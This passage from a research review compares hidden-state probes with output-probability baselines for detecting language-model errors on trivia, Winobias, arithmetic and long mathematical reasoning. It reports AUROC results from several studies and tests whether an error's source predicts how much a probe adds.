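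Gains of this size don't require a very good probe. Majority voting always fails when one wrong answer makes up more than half the samples, so any method that sometimes picks a different answer will beat it. The noisy imaginary probe did this with 32 samples.

Orgad and colleagues also report a small gain on questions that the model mostly gets right. This result is more informative because a noisy probe should lose accuracy on those questions, since it sometimes replaces a right majority answer with a wrong minority one. Together with the gains elsewhere, it is good evidence that the probe distinguished right from wrong answers to the same question.

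Xi and colleagues found no such advantage on TriviaQA with Qwen3-14B. Their model reasoned before answering and Mistral-7b-instruct did not, so reasoning may bring into the output some of the information missing from Mistral's. Comparing one model with and without reasoning could test this. Servedio and colleagues' trouble with statements based on models' own answers is another reason not to generalise from one favourable case.

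Orgad and colleagues' other tasks show how much a probe's lead can depend on the model's output. Winobias tests whether a model links a pronoun to the right person when doing so goes against a gender stereotype. The columns give AUROCs. The best output score is the highest AUROC among several scores based on token probabilities or on the model's judgement of its own answer.

| Model and task | Best output score | Probe at the end of the question | Probe at the exact answer |
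|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b-instruct, Winobias | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct, Winobias | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct, mathematics | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct, mathematics | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.95 |

On Winobias, more than half of the probe's lead is already present at the end of the question. A model that follows stereotypes will fail on sentences that contradict them, and a probe can recognise such sentences before the model answers. The probe therefore adds information that the output probabilities miss, but this information is about the kind of question.

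In mathematics, by contrast, a probe on Mistral that reads only the question predicts errors no better than the output probabilities do, and reading the answer adds 0.20. Llama's probe at the answer is about as good as Mistral's, but it beats the output probabilities by only 0.06 because Llama's are much better than Mistral's. The two models' hidden states seem about equally informative, but more of that information reaches Llama's output probabilities. How much a probe adds on one model is therefore a poor guide to how much it will add on another.

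### Errors in the middle of a chain of reasoning

When a mathematics problem has a long solution, researchers can ask when an attempt went wrong. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, using Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which reason at length before answering. They took attempts that ended in a wrong answer, cut them off at various points and let the model continue several times from each point. The share of continuations that reach the right answer shows whether the attempt could still have succeeded at that point.

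Suppose that share is 0.6, 0.4, 0.7, 0.05 and 0 at five successive points. The highest share from each point onward is 0.7 at the first three points and 0.05 at the fourth. Subhnil and colleagues treat an attempt as lost once this value is 0.1 or less, so this one was lost at the fourth point, perhaps because of a sign error just before it. They call an attempt a capability gap if it was lost from the start, and a near miss if it could still have succeeded at every point they tested. This example belongs to a group between the two, in which a single step made the failure final.

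Their main probe is a small neural network that reads the hidden states of each step in turn, trained to predict whether the final answer was right. Its AUROC was 0.81 for both models. The best baseline without hidden states used eleven features of the visible text, such as how often the model checks its work or backtracks, and reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger.

In both cases, the interval for the difference excludes zero but lies entirely below 0.05, the smallest difference the team had decided beforehand would count. Adding the probe's score to the text features improved the prediction, so the hidden states do contain a little extra information. A logistic regression on the same eleven features did worse than the decision-tree method the team used, and would have made the probe look better by comparison.

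The probe missed some types of failure more often than others. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it gave a score of at least 0.5 to 81 percent of the attempts ruined by a single step, compared with 47 percent of the near misses. After controls for difficulty, length, the position of the answer and the initial chance of success, the difference was 12.5 percentage points (95 percent interval 10.4 to 14.3). With the smaller model it was 3.7 points (1.2 to 6.4), below the minimum of 8 that the team had set. The probe missed capability gaps about as often as single-step failures. Subhnil and colleagues did not measure how the text baseline performs on each type.

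These misses track the model's confidence more closely than the answer's correctness. When the model narrowly gets an answer wrong, another attempt could easily end differently, and the hidden states may still reflect that. But if the rest of the solution builds on a sign error, every later step agrees with the wrong result.

The hidden states contain information about the difference between near misses and single-step failures. A second probe, trained on the same states but with the success rates of continuations as labels, ranked near misses higher, whereas the main probe ranked them lower. The two probes also differ in several other design choices, so the labels may not fully explain the reversal. Still, a correctness probe may miss a type of error because of how it was trained, even if the hidden states contain the information needed to detect it.

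In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave models with 3 to 8 billion parameters arithmetic problems of two to four steps and replaced an earlier answer in the conversation with a wrong one. The wrong answer could be too large by 1 or by a factor of ten, or have the wrong unit. A linear probe distinguished the altered conversations from the originals with AUROCs between 0.985 and 0.997, but the models hardly ever expressed doubt. When asked to rate their confidence, they almost always gave extreme values, and the answers they rated lowest were wrong about as often as those they rated highest.

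The probe clearly carries information that stated confidence lacks. It is less clear whether the probe adds anything to the output probabilities, although the best of six measures based on them reached only 0.57 to 0.69. All six describe the text the model wrote after the wrong number and leave out the probability it assigned to the wrong number itself, which ought to be low if the model would have calculated correctly.

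The probe may also be detecting something simpler than an arithmetic mistake. Most of its AUROC appears after a single layer, which leaves little computation for checking the arithmetic. The problems come from templates with fixed sets of numbers, so an altered value could stand out because it is unusually large or not round. Goel and colleagues partly addressed this by training on four kinds of error and testing on the fifth, where AUROC stayed above 0.91. A classifier trained on the numbers in the text would be a more direct control.

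Detecting the altered number did not help predict the outcome. Among the altered conversations, the same probe distinguished final answers spoiled by the change from the others only at chance level (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53). This probe was trained to find alterations, and one trained on outcomes might do better. The change could also spoil few answers, because the models solved only 23 to 31 percent of the problems even without an inserted error. When the model was allowed to recalculate the wrong value, the probe flagged 32 to 39 percent of cases instead of 96 to 100 percent, but accuracy did not improve.

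### Whether the source of an error predicts the gain

These cases can be used to test the plausible hypothesis that a probe adds the most information when an error arises during the computation, or when the model could give the right answer but doesn't, and the least when the false belief is stored in the model's weights. The table compares each probe with the best baseline in its study that used no hidden states, except that the baselines for Cheang and colleagues use only the output. Values are AUROCs unless marked as percentages.

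| Source of the errors | Study and model | Baseline | Probe | Interval or test of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer present but ranked too low | Gekhman and colleagues, three models | Best of three output scores | 14–57% higher | p < 0.05 |
| Financial calculation, confident answers | Wang, Qwen3-8B | 0.646 | 0.766 | Excludes zero |
| Long mathematical reasoning | Subhnil and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 0.77 | 0.81 | Excludes zero, below 0.05 |
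| False association | Cheang and colleagues, LLaMA-3-8B | 0.62 | 0.69 | – |
| Guess about an unfamiliar person | Cheang and colleagues, LLaMA-3-8B | 0.86 | 0.93 | – |

The claim that models can have right answers they don't express is the best supported part. Gekhman and colleagues' result, Orgad and colleagues' selection experiment, and the errors Simhi and colleagues found on questions that a model usually answers correctly all support it. In each case, the model demonstrably produces the right answer under other conditions or ranks it highly by some internal score. But the amount of unexpressed knowledge varies greatly between models, and comparisons with untrained baselines probably exaggerate it.

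How much the probe adds on stored false beliefs (false associations) depends on how one measures the gain. Its AUROC is 0.07 higher than that of the best output score on both false associations and guesses. As a share of the distance to a perfect AUROC, however, the gain is 18 percent for false associations and 50 percent for guesses. The hypothesis is right that most false associations stay undetected, but it is wrong if it means that output probabilities would do nearly as well, because they do even worse than the probe on these errors.

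The claim about computation fits the evidence least well. Wang's probe has a large lead on calculations, but most of that lead is present before the model starts calculating. Subhnil and colleagues' probe missed four out of five attempts that failed because of a single bad step. Orgad and colleagues' mathematics result with Mistral does fit the claim, because the probe's lead appears only at the answer.

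Whether a probe can detect an error may depend less on the error's source than on whether the hidden state still contains information that conflicts with the answer at the token where the probe reads it. Such a conflict exists when a model gets a question wrong that it usually answers correctly. A sign error may also create one at the moment the model makes it. Once the solution has continued from the wrong sign for several pages, the hidden state may conflict with the error no more than it would with a false fact learned in training.

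One detail in Subhnil and colleagues' data supports this reading. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the main probe's score was lower at the fatal step than at other steps equally far into the same attempt, even though most of these attempts ended with a score above one half. They detected no such dip in the smaller model, where they had about a tenth as many cases. Reading the probe during the reasoning might therefore catch errors that it misses at the end, but the right moment is hard to find. The team trained another probe to locate the fatal step in the smaller model, but in all ten runs it failed to beat a rule based only on the attempt's length.
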